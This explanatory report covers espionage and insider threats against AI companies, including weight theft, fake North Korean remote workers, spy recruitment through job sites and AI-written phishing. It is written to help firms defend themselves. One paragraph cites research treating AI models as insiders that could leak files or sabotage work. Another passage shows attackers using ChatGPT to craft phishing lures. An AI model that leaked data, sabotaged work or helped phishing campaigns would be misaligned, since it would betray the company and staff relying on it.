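# How AI companies and their staff are targeted by spying, surveillance and influence, and how they can protect themselves

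## What outsiders want from AI companies, and how staff become a way in

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold information and make decisions that many outsiders care about. Governments want their research, competitors want to match their products, criminals want money, and campaigners want them to behave differently. Some try to break in over the internet, while others go through staff, who already have the passwords, badges and knowledge that outsiders lack. In security work, an insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a company's people, premises, systems or information. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm, whether intentionally, under pressure, after being deceived or by mistake.

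Outsiders use espionage to get information that its owner keeps secret. They use surveillance to learn about people's lives and movements, such as where an executive is staying, whom a researcher meets or who is short of money. An influence operation is a planned, concealed effort to change what people believe or decide, for its sponsor's benefit.

One activity often helps another. Williams reports in *The Spectator* that Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the FBI attributes to China, got deep inside more than a dozen of the largest American telecoms companies and picked out valuable targets there. Access to a phone network can show whom a person calls, which helps outsiders decide which employee to approach. A close personal relationship could serve all three aims at once. That worry surfaced at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, when reports emerged that US intelligence suspected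 a woman close to its chief executive of spying for China, according to *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* (Ma, 2026).

### What the companies hold

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computers, and the owner cannot take the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly all of which a thief avoids. A thief could also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution.

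Training methods may be worth as much to a competent rival as model weights, and they are harder to protect. They include the mix of data, the settings that keep a long training run stable, and the experiments that failed. A researcher can remember much of this. Methods also help to make the next model, whereas weights go out of date as better models appear. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) explains that stealing such research lets a foreign adversary close a technological gap without paying for the work or waiting for it. Stolen designs for chips and data centres help in the same way. Much of this information legally counts as a trade secret, meaning valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that fails to take those steps may lose the legal protection as well as the information.

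Outsiders also want unreleased plans (launch dates, prices, deals under negotiation) and customer data. A company can become a target because of whom it serves. The *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* from the American security company CrowdStrike describes China-linked groups that break into technology suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers, and one group that targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia because they may carry government correspondence.

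Last, the people who run these companies decide which models to release, who to sell them to and what to tell lawmakers. An outsider who can sway such a decision may not need to steal anything. Frank Cilluffo, a former US homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced models. What matters, he said, is "who holds the keys right now", and that is no longer only the government.

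### Who does the targeting

States have the most patience and money. Defense One reports that at the same hearing, former national security adviser H.R. McMaster said America's long focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but it has not set up a dedicated framework for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spying. The witnesses at the hearing were former officials giving opinions, and they did not present new cases.

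Of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions that the security vendor CrowdStrike observed against technology firms between April 2025 and March 2026, it attributed more than 58% to groups with links to China. The figure reflects only what CrowdStrike could detect and felt able to attribute, and the company sells protection against such intrusions. Its published summary doesn't give the number of intrusions behind the percentage. The technology category is also broad. The trade site TechInformed lists it as including computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, so AI laboratories are only a small part of it.

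CrowdStrike's marketing also goes further than its data. In its own summary, the company infers from Chinese industrial policy that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China. But in the headline of the June press release launching the report, CrowdStrike (2026) claimed that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The 58% figure does support the view that, among the state hackers a large American vendor can see, China-linked groups are the most active against technology firms, but it doesn't show how likely any one AI company is to be targeted. An American vendor is presumably also badly placed to see American operations against Chinese firms.

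Those operations exist, according to the officials who direct them. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told a conference in Washington on 8 September 2026 that competition with China requires different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is now held by the private sector, the trade outlet MeriTalk reports. Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology are among the targets. China's commerce ministry responded three days later, expressing "grave concerns" and threatening to punish offenders under the country's Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

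American officials have traditionally distinguished spying for national security from spying to enrich particular companies. The ministry used that distinction against them in its longer Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), which cites a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order. Both bar the collection of foreign firms' trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. The distinction now looks less clear than it did. In an interview for Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Ellis had already described helping US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" as part of the agency's top priority. His predecessor, David Cohen, has since argued for dropping the ban on passing stolen economic secrets to American companies, with oversight to prevent favouritism, according to *间谍要伪装成商人卧底中国？*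 (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese news site Guancha. Cohen's argument implies that the ban still stands.

*The Washington Post* reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon was planning to send out operatives posing as businesspeople, with no visible tie to the US government, to work against China and other American competitors. According to IANS's *Pentagon plans deep-cover spy programme to wage economic warfare on China* (2026), which summarises the story, half a dozen unnamed people described the plan, said it was not yet operational and called its legal authority murky. The Pentagon denied it outright. Ma notes that it gave the same denial to a *Politico* report of an office for secretly sabotaging foreign technology programmes. A security team should give the reported plan less weight than Ellis's speech, which is on the record. Whether or not the plan is real, a Chinese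 AI company has the same reasons for caution as an American one, and a company in a third country cannot assume that only one country's spies might be behind an approach from a friendly-looking investor.

Some states want money. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima uses false identities to get remote jobs at technology firms and sends the earnings home. CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which a person rather than an automated program types the commands, to this group. This figure and the 58% for China add up to more than 100% because they count different things.

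Criminals account for 65% of hands-on-keyboard operations against technology firms in CrowdStrike's data, which leaves Famous Chollima with about a sixth at most. Extortion gangs named 572 technology organisations on the websites where they threaten to publish stolen files, and brokers advertised access to 277, nearly 30% more than before. Criminals have little use for a research plan except to ransom it back to the company or sell it to someone else.

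Through distillation, rivals can imitate a model's behaviour without an insider, a break-in or a copy of its weights. They put large numbers of questions to the model and train their own model on the answers. Williams quotes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by entities based mainly in China. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has accused Chinese firms of distillation through large networks of accounts. Rivals can also hire a company's staff, which is lawful unless the new hires bring files or secrets with them.

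Activists are the least documented of these groups, and CrowdStrike's summary has no figure for them. They would mostly want to find a document that embarrasses the company or to delay a release, so internal messages probably matter more to them than model weights do.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in 2026 either, but this is less certain because it is based on an absence of news rather than a systematic review.

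Several real events could be mistaken for the theft of model weights. Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The leak exposed proprietary technology and internal plans, but not the model behind the tool. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. Intruders have also got into Microsoft's email systems, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a breach at a leading AI company, but no loss of weights has been confirmed.

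How much the empty record should reassure a company depends almost entirely on how good detection and disclosure are. A theft enters the record only if the victim notices it, somebody discloses it, and outsiders can confirm it. If, to use invented numbers, each of these happens half the time, one theft in eight becomes public. Someone who began with even odds that a single theft had taken place would, after hearing nothing, still put the chance at about 47%. If each step happened nine times in ten, hearing nothing would lower the chance to about 21%.

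There are reasons to think that the theft of an AI model might never become public. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and a spy service that has obtained a model gains nothing by announcing it. A company that reports a theft could lose customers and investors. Bengio and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They add that developers lack access to classified intelligence about threats, so a government could in principle know of a theft that the victim has missed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among the field's needs. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing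 to AI laboratories and could profit from the paper's advice. Their call for trusted channels through which laboratories can report incidents is nonetheless consistent with an incomplete public record.

There are also reasons to think thefts are rare. Weights are large files, so a company can watch for attempts to move them. A thief also needs expensive chips to run a stolen model at scale. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of models whose weights anyone can download, so a would-be thief could wait and download a similar model instead.

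The lack of reported thefts of leading models is probably better evidence about amateurs and criminal gangs than about states. An amateur or a gang would be likely to publish a stolen model or try to sell it, and somebody would notice. A state service would keep the theft secret, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

### Four ways an insider becomes a channel

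*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that US government definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", including by carelessness or mistake. It argues that AI models with access to sensitive systems should now count as insider risks too, since a model can leak information or sabotage work much as an employee can. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence for deliberate misconduct by models comes from artificial tests, but a model that mishandles a confidential file by mistake is a more ordinary problem.

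The following example shows how staff can become a way in. A company has a forty-page document describing how it trained its latest model, and four members of staff can open it. The details are invented except where a source is named.

Some insiders act by choice. An engineer who has decided to found a competing firm might copy the account to a personal drive in the month before resigning, without anyone suggesting it. Real cases have reached court, including that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who was convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to Fox News.

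A researcher earns a little extra money by giving a consultant general opinions about the AI market. After six months, the questions become narrower and the payments larger. Then the consultant mentions the researcher's parents, who live abroad, and how much easier an official there could make their lives. The researcher hands over the document. Here an outsider recruited the insider and then used coercion, and the insider had no wish to take the document until the outsider created one.

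Recruitment can also be quite open. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes China's Thousand Talents Program, which was launched in 2008 to draw scientists and their research to China. It cites a 2019 *New York Times* report that 600 of the program's recruits worked for American companies. ITIF regards economic espionage as a significant part of the program. But membership alone does not show that a person stole anything, and a company that treats it as proof will wrong some of its own staff.

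Social engineering means deceiving or persuading a person into giving access or information. For example, a project manager gets a message that appears to come from a colleague in another office, who has lost access just before a deadline and needs the account within the hour. The project manager believes it because the name, photograph and project details are right, but someone else wrote it. This kind of social engineering, which uses a message imitating a trusted sender, is called phishing. Social engineering can also happen face to face, through elicitation, where somebody draws out information in what seems an ordinary conversation.

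A company can lose control of information without any action by an outsider. For example, a contractor who has to summarise the account by morning might paste it into a personal chatbot subscription that the company has not approved. Anthropic lost control of its own code through a packaging error, and as far as the OECD's summary indicates, no attacker was involved.

If this company gave every applicant a perfect test of honesty, the engineer would fail, at least if they already intended to steal when interviewed. The researcher would pass, because there was no consultant or threat at that point. The contractor would pass too, as would the project manager, an unusually helpful colleague whose helpfulness the impostor relied on. Of these four cases, hiring honest people would prevent only the one in which the insider arrives meaning to steal.

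Real cases will overlap. The researcher was deceived about the consultant before being threatened by him, and a careless upload can give an outsider material for a later approach. The distinctions are still worth keeping because each person needs something different from the company. The researcher needs someone they can tell about the threat without losing their job. The project manager needs a way to confirm that a request is real even when the message looks perfect, and the contractor needs an approved tool that is as easy to use as the forbidden one. Treating all of them as suspected thieves would make the researcher, in particular, less likely to speak up.

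## Hiring without admitting impostors or foreign agents

Hiring checks let a company turn an outsider away before giving them access to its systems. An impostor applies under somebody else's name, and a careful employer can often catch one because the name, face, address and work history have to fit together. A foreign agent with a genuine passport and doctorate is much harder to spot, since they are hiding only who they work for. Most of the public evidence is about impostors, and much of that is about North Korea.

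### How the North Korean schemes work

In April 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. From about 2021 to October 2024, the two Americans had helped North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, including many in the Fortune 500. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* explains how they did it.

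The conspirators used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans. A worker overseas applied for a remote job as one of these people and, once hired, had the employer send a laptop to an accomplice's home in the United States. The accomplice put the laptop online and attached a KVM switch, a device that lets someone far away use the laptop's keyboard, screen and mouse. To the employer, the worker appeared to be an American working from home. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together kept hundreds of employers' computers in their homes. The wages went to shell companies' accounts, and much of the money then went abroad.

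Some helpers specialise. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to five years in prison for a scheme to steal Americans' identities and sell them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Christina Chapman, whose sentencing Fortune (2025) reported, ran a laptop farm from home and filled in identity forms for the workers, charging them $176,850 for this help.

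AI makes fake job applicants more convincing. Anthropic (2025) reported that fraudsters were using it to create false identities. According to InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike sees AI innovation driving new wave of cyber espionage* (2026), CrowdStrike has found that Famous Chollima, the North Korean group described earlier, applies for jobs using "AI-enhanced personas" and American front companies. A profile photograph that matches the face on a video call is therefore weak evidence of identity, because the impostor may have fabricated the photograph, altered the video, or both.

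### Stolen wages and stolen secrets

These cases mostly document wage fraud. The Wangs' scheme brought the North Korean government more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. Averaged over 100 companies, that is roughly $50,000 in revenue for North Korea and $30,000 in damage per company, amounts that would be negligible for a large AI company.

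The clean-up can cost more than the wages, because an employer that discovers an impostor has to check everything the impostor had access to. Two more Americans, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison in separate cases in May 2026. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* puts the combined wages in the two cases at $1.2 million and the employers' clean-up costs at more than $1.5 million. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

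A good performance review is not evidence that an employee is who they say they are, because an impostor who wants the salary has good reason to do the job well and stay unnoticed. The Justice Department cites a 2022 government advisory that put individual earnings at up to $300,000 a year, so some of these workers presumably satisfied their managers.

The Wang case also involved theft of secrets, according to court documents. Between January and April 2024, an overseas conspirator got into the laptop and files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen files included technical data under American arms-export controls. Both Wangs admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also admitted conspiracy to commit identity theft, but neither pleaded guilty to stealing secrets. Eight other people under indictment were still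 at large when the department announced the sentences, so no court had tested the charges against them. The department did not name the employers, and outsiders cannot tell from this case whether any of them was an AI laboratory.

Wage fraud ends when the employer stops paying, but theft may only come to light then, because a dismissed worker who has copied files can still sell them or demand money to keep them private. The Justice Department says that North Korean remote workers have stolen data and used it to extort employers. A company that discovers an impostor should therefore find out what the person copied before treating the case as a payroll problem.

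### From application to first login

A background check on a stolen identity will usually come back clean, because the American whose name is on the form exists, has no criminal record and did go to that university. The check doesn't establish that the applicant is that person. The most reliable remedy is for every new hire to bring an original identity document to an office, or to a trusted agent near their home, where somebody compares it with their face. Warning signs include an applicant who keeps finding reasons not to appear, or whose phone number or bank account turns up in another candidate's application. For a highly paid researcher, the cost of a flight is trivial. Companies are more likely to skip the meeting for a short-term contractor, who may still get a working account.

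The person on screen in a video interview may be a stand-in who will never do the job, or may be reading out answers from a chatbot. Signs can include a face that blurs when a hand passes in front of it, long pauses followed by fluent but general answers, and no knowledge of the city the candidate claims to live in. Bad connections, nerves and working in a second language produce some of the same signs in honest people, so an interviewer with doubts should arrange another conversation, preferably in person, rather than reject the candidate. It also helps if the interviewer speaks to the new employee again in the first week and returns to a problem they solved together at interview, which a substitute will struggle to discuss.

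References can come from accomplices. The Wangs set up companies called Hopana Tech, Tony WKJ and Independent Lab so that overseas workers would seem to belong to real American businesses, but the companies had no employees or operations. Anyone checking a reference should find the former employer's number independently and ask for someone the applicant did not name. A company website that is newer than the job it is supposed to confirm is a reason to ask questions, but not to reject the applicant, because many genuine start-ups are small, obscure or already closed.

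A laptop farm is most exposed when the employer delivers the laptop. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes how, in the Knoot and Prince cases, employers posted computers to the two men's homes, believing that their new staff lived there, and the men installed remote desktop programs on the computers. An employer can find these programs by listing the software on the machine. A KVM switch is harder to find this way because it can pass for an ordinary screen and keyboard, so the security team also has to check which devices are attached. Other signs are a last-minute change of delivery address and two unrelated employees who share an address. Checking where the laptop connects to the internet does not help much, because the laptop is in the United States. Handing over the laptop at the same meeting as the identity check makes the scheme much harder,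 because the accomplice would have to pass for the person on the identity document.

An impostor who passes these checks still needs access to something valuable. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports that the security vendor Material Security found suspected North Korean workers who had reached onboarding, some at companies where any new account could open sensitive files. New staff should start with access only to what their first tasks require, and the company should notice if someone spends the first few days opening unrelated documents. Curious newcomers do this too, so the first response should be a conversation with their manager.

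### What Anthropic told investors

In October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which sets out risks that investors should consider. In a version amended before the listing, Anthropic states that it has been, and expects to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

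This statement is stronger evidence than a warning that something "could" happen. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and they lose little by adding such warnings. This statement reports something that has already happened, and a company that misleads investors about its past can face lawsuits. It omits the number of applicants, any country behind them and whether any of them got a job.

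According to Constantin, Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The warning shows that Anthropic considers such pressure a real possibility, but it is not evidence that anyone has yet applied it.

### How far vetting should go

An ordinary commercial background check looks up a name in criminal, education and employment records. It can miss a stolen identity, and it will miss an applicant who uses their real name but secretly works for someone else. Some security specialists therefore want something closer to a government security clearance, in which investigators examine an applicant's finances and foreign ties, talk to people who know the applicant, and keep checking afterwards.

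Gekker and colleagues include vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" among the areas where companies and government should work together, but their experts did not rank it among the ten most important priorities. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI's counterintelligence division made a narrower request when the Justice Department announced a set of guilty pleas in North Korean cases, asking companies to improve how they vet remote workers.

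The largest laboratories are already hiring people from law enforcement and intelligence. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that deal with internal risk, according to Constantin. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that its personnel vetting is strict. These hires don't show how thoroughly either company vets ordinary applicants.

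An AI company can't simply copy the security clearance system. Governments grant clearances for government work, and the United States reserves them almost entirely for its own citizens. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so adopting the same citizenship rule would exclude people they depend on. Investigations can also take months, and a researcher with several job offers may not wait.

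The more serious objection is that deeper vetting easily turns into suspicion by nationality. Nationality is a poor filter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a company, ten of them are agents, and 3,000 come from one country. Even if all ten agents came from that country, treating everyone from there as a suspect would wrongly flag 299 people for every agent. A careful interview and records check that caught eight of the ten agents and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest applicants would do far better. It would still wrongly flag about 200 people, so a flag from either method can only be a reason to look further.

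The North Korean cases are further evidence against screening by nationality. The applicants were Americans on paper, and the Wangs, Knoot and Prince were US nationals. An employer that closely examined only foreign applicants would have given these applicants little scrutiny.

Nationality does matter under some laws. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's account of Anthropic's filing, explains that people of certain nationalities may need official authorisation before they can see some technology or source code, even inside the United States. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, limits the data that companies may give to employees who are in China or have certain connections with it. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its export-control compliance has not always worked and that it has reported breaches voluntarily. These rules are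 binding, but they concern particular technology and data, and a lawyer can deal with them when the company makes an offer. They do not mean that a person who needs an authorisation is more likely to steal. American law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company that applies the rules too broadly can break the law too.

Wrongly suspecting staff can also weaken security. A researcher who leaves because colleagues treat them as a spy legally takes years of knowledge with them, perhaps to a competitor abroad. Those who stay may hesitate to report a threat to the security team, especially if they already feel under suspicion because of where their family lives.

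There is a strong case for checking identity more thoroughly for every hire. Clearance-like screening is reasonable only for the few jobs that give access to model weights, training methods or the systems that protect them. For those jobs, the company should ask every candidate the same questions, whatever their nationality, and let candidates respond to any doubts before it decides. This screening would still miss some agents, but a nationality rule would also miss some and would do more damage to honest staff.

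### When the job or the person changes

Someone hired to answer customers' technical questions may, two years later, be running the machines that store model weights, and the company may never have checked them for anything beyond the first job. Contractors who become permanent employees can also go unchecked. The company should run a new check before giving anyone the access that comes with a sensitive role. It should confirm that the person doing the work is the one it hired, which matters most for remote staff, and ask about outside jobs, investments and any obligations that might conflict with the role. An undeclared second employer is worth following up, although the person may well have forgotten to mention a side project.

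Checks at hiring cannot find someone whom an outsider recruits later, like the researcher in the earlier example, who had nothing to hide at the interview. If a company repeats the checks every five years and recruitment is equally likely at any time, the next check will come an average of two and a half years after recruitment. Yearly checks reduce the average to six months, which is still far longer than it takes to copy a file. A repeat check will also find only what leaves a trace, such as an unexplained payment. A threat against an employee's parent may leave none, and the company will probably learn of it only if the employee reports it. New staff should therefore be told in their first week whom to call if someone threatens them or their family.

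## Recognising recruitment, phishing and romantic approaches to staff

Most approaches to staff start with an ordinary-looking message, such as a job advertisement, a customer's complaint or a friendly note. Employees can seldom tell from this first message who is behind it, but they can notice what the sender asks for later. The company can also make sure that one mistake by an employee does little damage.

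### Recruitment through job sites

On 3 June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that China's military intelligence services were recruiting people through online job sites. The warning was their first joint bulletin of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

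The American edition, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, describes how such a recruitment usually goes. Intelligence officers or their helpers pose as recruiters or consultants for a firm that claims to be outside China. They advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online, and the recruiter may ask about the applicant's contacts in government. The applicant then writes a trial report on a broad subject such as international trade. The recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app. The recruiter pays a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report and offers more for more sensitive material. The money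 often comes from the account of somebody the applicant has never met.

The harmless start matters because many people who would ignore an advertisement asking for secrets would write two thousand words about trade policy for $500. When the client starts asking for sensitive information, the writer has already taken the money, may not have told their employer, and knows the client as someone polite who pays on time. According to a case study in NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, New Zealand's edition of the warning, people have often shared more than they otherwise would have by the time they realise the client is not genuine.

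Recruiters used to rely more on contacting targets directly, typically with a flattering message on LinkedIn. The Record reports that they are now moving towards advertisements that targets answer. This weakens the standard advice, which NZSIS repeats, to be wary of unsolicited offers, because someone who found the advertisement, sent a CV and passed an interview does not feel that anyone has approached them.

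Direct approaches still happen, as reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of a Singapore consultancy who offered $300 for articles on no particular topic, with unlimited bonuses. When he moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson", supposedly of a New York firm, asked for help with research on Chinese repression abroad and later sent a link to a document. The link resembled others that Chinese state-backed actors had used to steal private files, although that does not prove who sent it. Harrison seems to have wanted someone to write for him. Thompson may only have wanted the recipient to open the link, in which case an employee who waited for a suspicious question before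 becoming careful would have been too late.

The bulletin is an intelligence assessment. The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, some of whom faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances, but they give no names or numbers. China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated". A week later, the FBI disclosed that it had seized more than 12 domains that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used for fictitious consultancies, according to Al Majalla's *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West*. The seizures are firmer evidence than a general warning because they concern particular websites, but they are not a court's finding about who ran them.

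### What carries over to AI staff

The bulletin focuses on government and military knowledge. The agencies list holders of security clearances, military personnel, and people such as academics and journalists who have only indirect access to government information. They do not mention AI companies, but some AI staff fit the description because the large laboratories hire from law enforcement and intelligence. NCSC (2025), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that fake consultancies, headhunters and think tanks were pursuing former officials as well as serving ones. A foreign intelligence service may therefore be more interested in the job a policy adviser left at a ministry last year than in their current work at an AI company.

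The same method could be used on engineers and researchers, since nothing in it depends on a military subject. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that foreign services also use networking sites to recruit people in sensitive private-sector and academic jobs, and try to recruit their friends and relatives. If the target worked in AI, the first report might cover published trends in the cost of training models, the second how large laboratories schedule their training runs, and the third which approaches they have tried and dropped. All three topics seem to be about the industry in general, but an honest report on the third could save a competitor months of failed experiments.

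British guidance that accompanied the bulletin warns that the information sought may not be classified or an obvious target, and that a person's insights and contacts can be "pieces of the jigsaw". This is especially relevant to AI companies, where a researcher may remember that a certain mix of data made a model worse without thinking of it as a secret. Unlike many secret government documents, that knowledge has no marking to show that it is secret.

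AI staff also get far more genuine offers than most officials do. Investors pay specialists for an hour's conversation, and rival laboratories recruit openly, so staff would soon ignore advice to treat every recruiter as a spy. A company can instead require approval for any paid writing or consulting about AI, grant it within a day or two for general subjects, and list the subjects that are always off limits. Some staff will resent the rule or lose outside income, but a researcher who receives an awkward question can refuse without having to work out who is asking.

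The Canadian guidance also lists signs of a false recruiter, some more useful than others. A recruiter can easily fix spelling mistakes, a generic job description or a stolen profile photograph, especially with AI. Mutual contacts prove little, because false recruiters add them to make a profile look legitimate. Better signs are those the recruiter can hardly avoid: higher pay for non-public information, payment from an account with no clear link to the company, and a supposed employer that can't give basic details about itself. An offer of more money for non-public information is reason enough to stop, even if the client turns out to be an ordinary investment fund.

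### The 2024 phishing campaign against OpenAI

In May 2024, a group that researchers call SweetSpecter emailed a small number of OpenAI's employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the attachment as a compressed folder named "some problems". Opening the file inside would have displayed a list of plausible ChatGPT error messages while installing a remote access trojan, a program that lets a distant operator control the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

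The security company Proofpoint reported a campaign in the same month against American AI experts. Its *Security Brief* names the same trojan, SugarGh0st, and a group it tracks as UNK_SweetSpecter. The campaign seems to have targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The two reports probably describe the same case, since the month, the group and the malware match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

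OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. But the group had also emailed some employees' personal accounts, which a company's mail filter does not protect. OpenAI counts the attempts as failures but does not say what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts. To cover this gap, a company has to persuade staff to report suspicious personal mail too, and offer to help them secure those accounts.

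The evidence about who was responsible is weaker than the evidence about what they did. OpenAI calls the group "suspected China-based" and relies on an unnamed source's assessment. Proofpoint found signs of Chinese-language operators in earlier campaigns, but could not link the attack with high confidence to a particular state objective.

Proofpoint noted that the malware and its delivery were not technically sophisticated. The group took more care in choosing its targets and pretext. Staff at a company with a popular product routinely help confused users, and a support request gives the sender a good reason to attach a file. OpenAI also found that users of ChatGPT accounts linked to the group's infrastructure had asked for attachment names that filters would not block and for variations on a job recruitment message. The second request suggests that the group was also preparing false job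 offers, which is another reason for one team to handle reports of both phishing and recruitment approaches.

### How persuasive AI-written phishing is

SweetSpecter had to pick a few targets and write to them convincingly. AI reduces the work enough that an attacker could do this for everyone in a company. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be counted.

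The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group got an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked on the link. A second got an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal message, all without human help, and 54% clicked. In the last group, where a human could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people and described the wrong person for 4%.

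The study's design doesn't quite support the claim that AI now matches human experts at phishing, though people often cite this result as proof. The experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The groups were also small. With about 25 people, an observed click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 72%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a replication.

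*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run as part of security training at a German university with 7,741 employees. The researchers started with only email addresses, searched the web for each one, and had AI models write personal messages to the 3,310 people in the main group. About 10% clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received generic emails written by either a person or an AI. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 employees, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and 24% clicked.

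Here the human clearly beat the AI when both had the same information. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computers, because of the university's privacy rules and because a real attacker might want to avoid a commercial service. They also had to warn staff of the phishing exercises a week beforehand. Both the small models and the warning probably lowered the click rate, and the volunteers in the earlier study may have been unusually ready to click. In both studies, a personal message worked several times better than a generic one. How close AI now comes to a skilled human is less clear, because both teams used models that are long out of date.

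In the German study, people with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as the others. According to the study, its models handled long profiles badly and drifted away from the details that would have made the emails convincing. A better model may not have this weakness, so researchers with long lists of publications should not count on being less likely to click.

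The most important change for a company is that targeted emails have become much cheaper to produce. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one person by hand, while the AI tool did it for about four cents. An attacker working by hand would probably concentrate on senior researchers, but at four cents an email, it is also worth targeting the receptionist, the recruiter and the contractor in the payroll team.

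AI can also help to catch these emails, though the evidence is mixed. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the genuine ones. But only 18 of the emails were genuine, so even a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail, too many for practical use, would have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 18 right. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filters on their emails, the filters caught one out of 3,949.

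### What phishing training achieves

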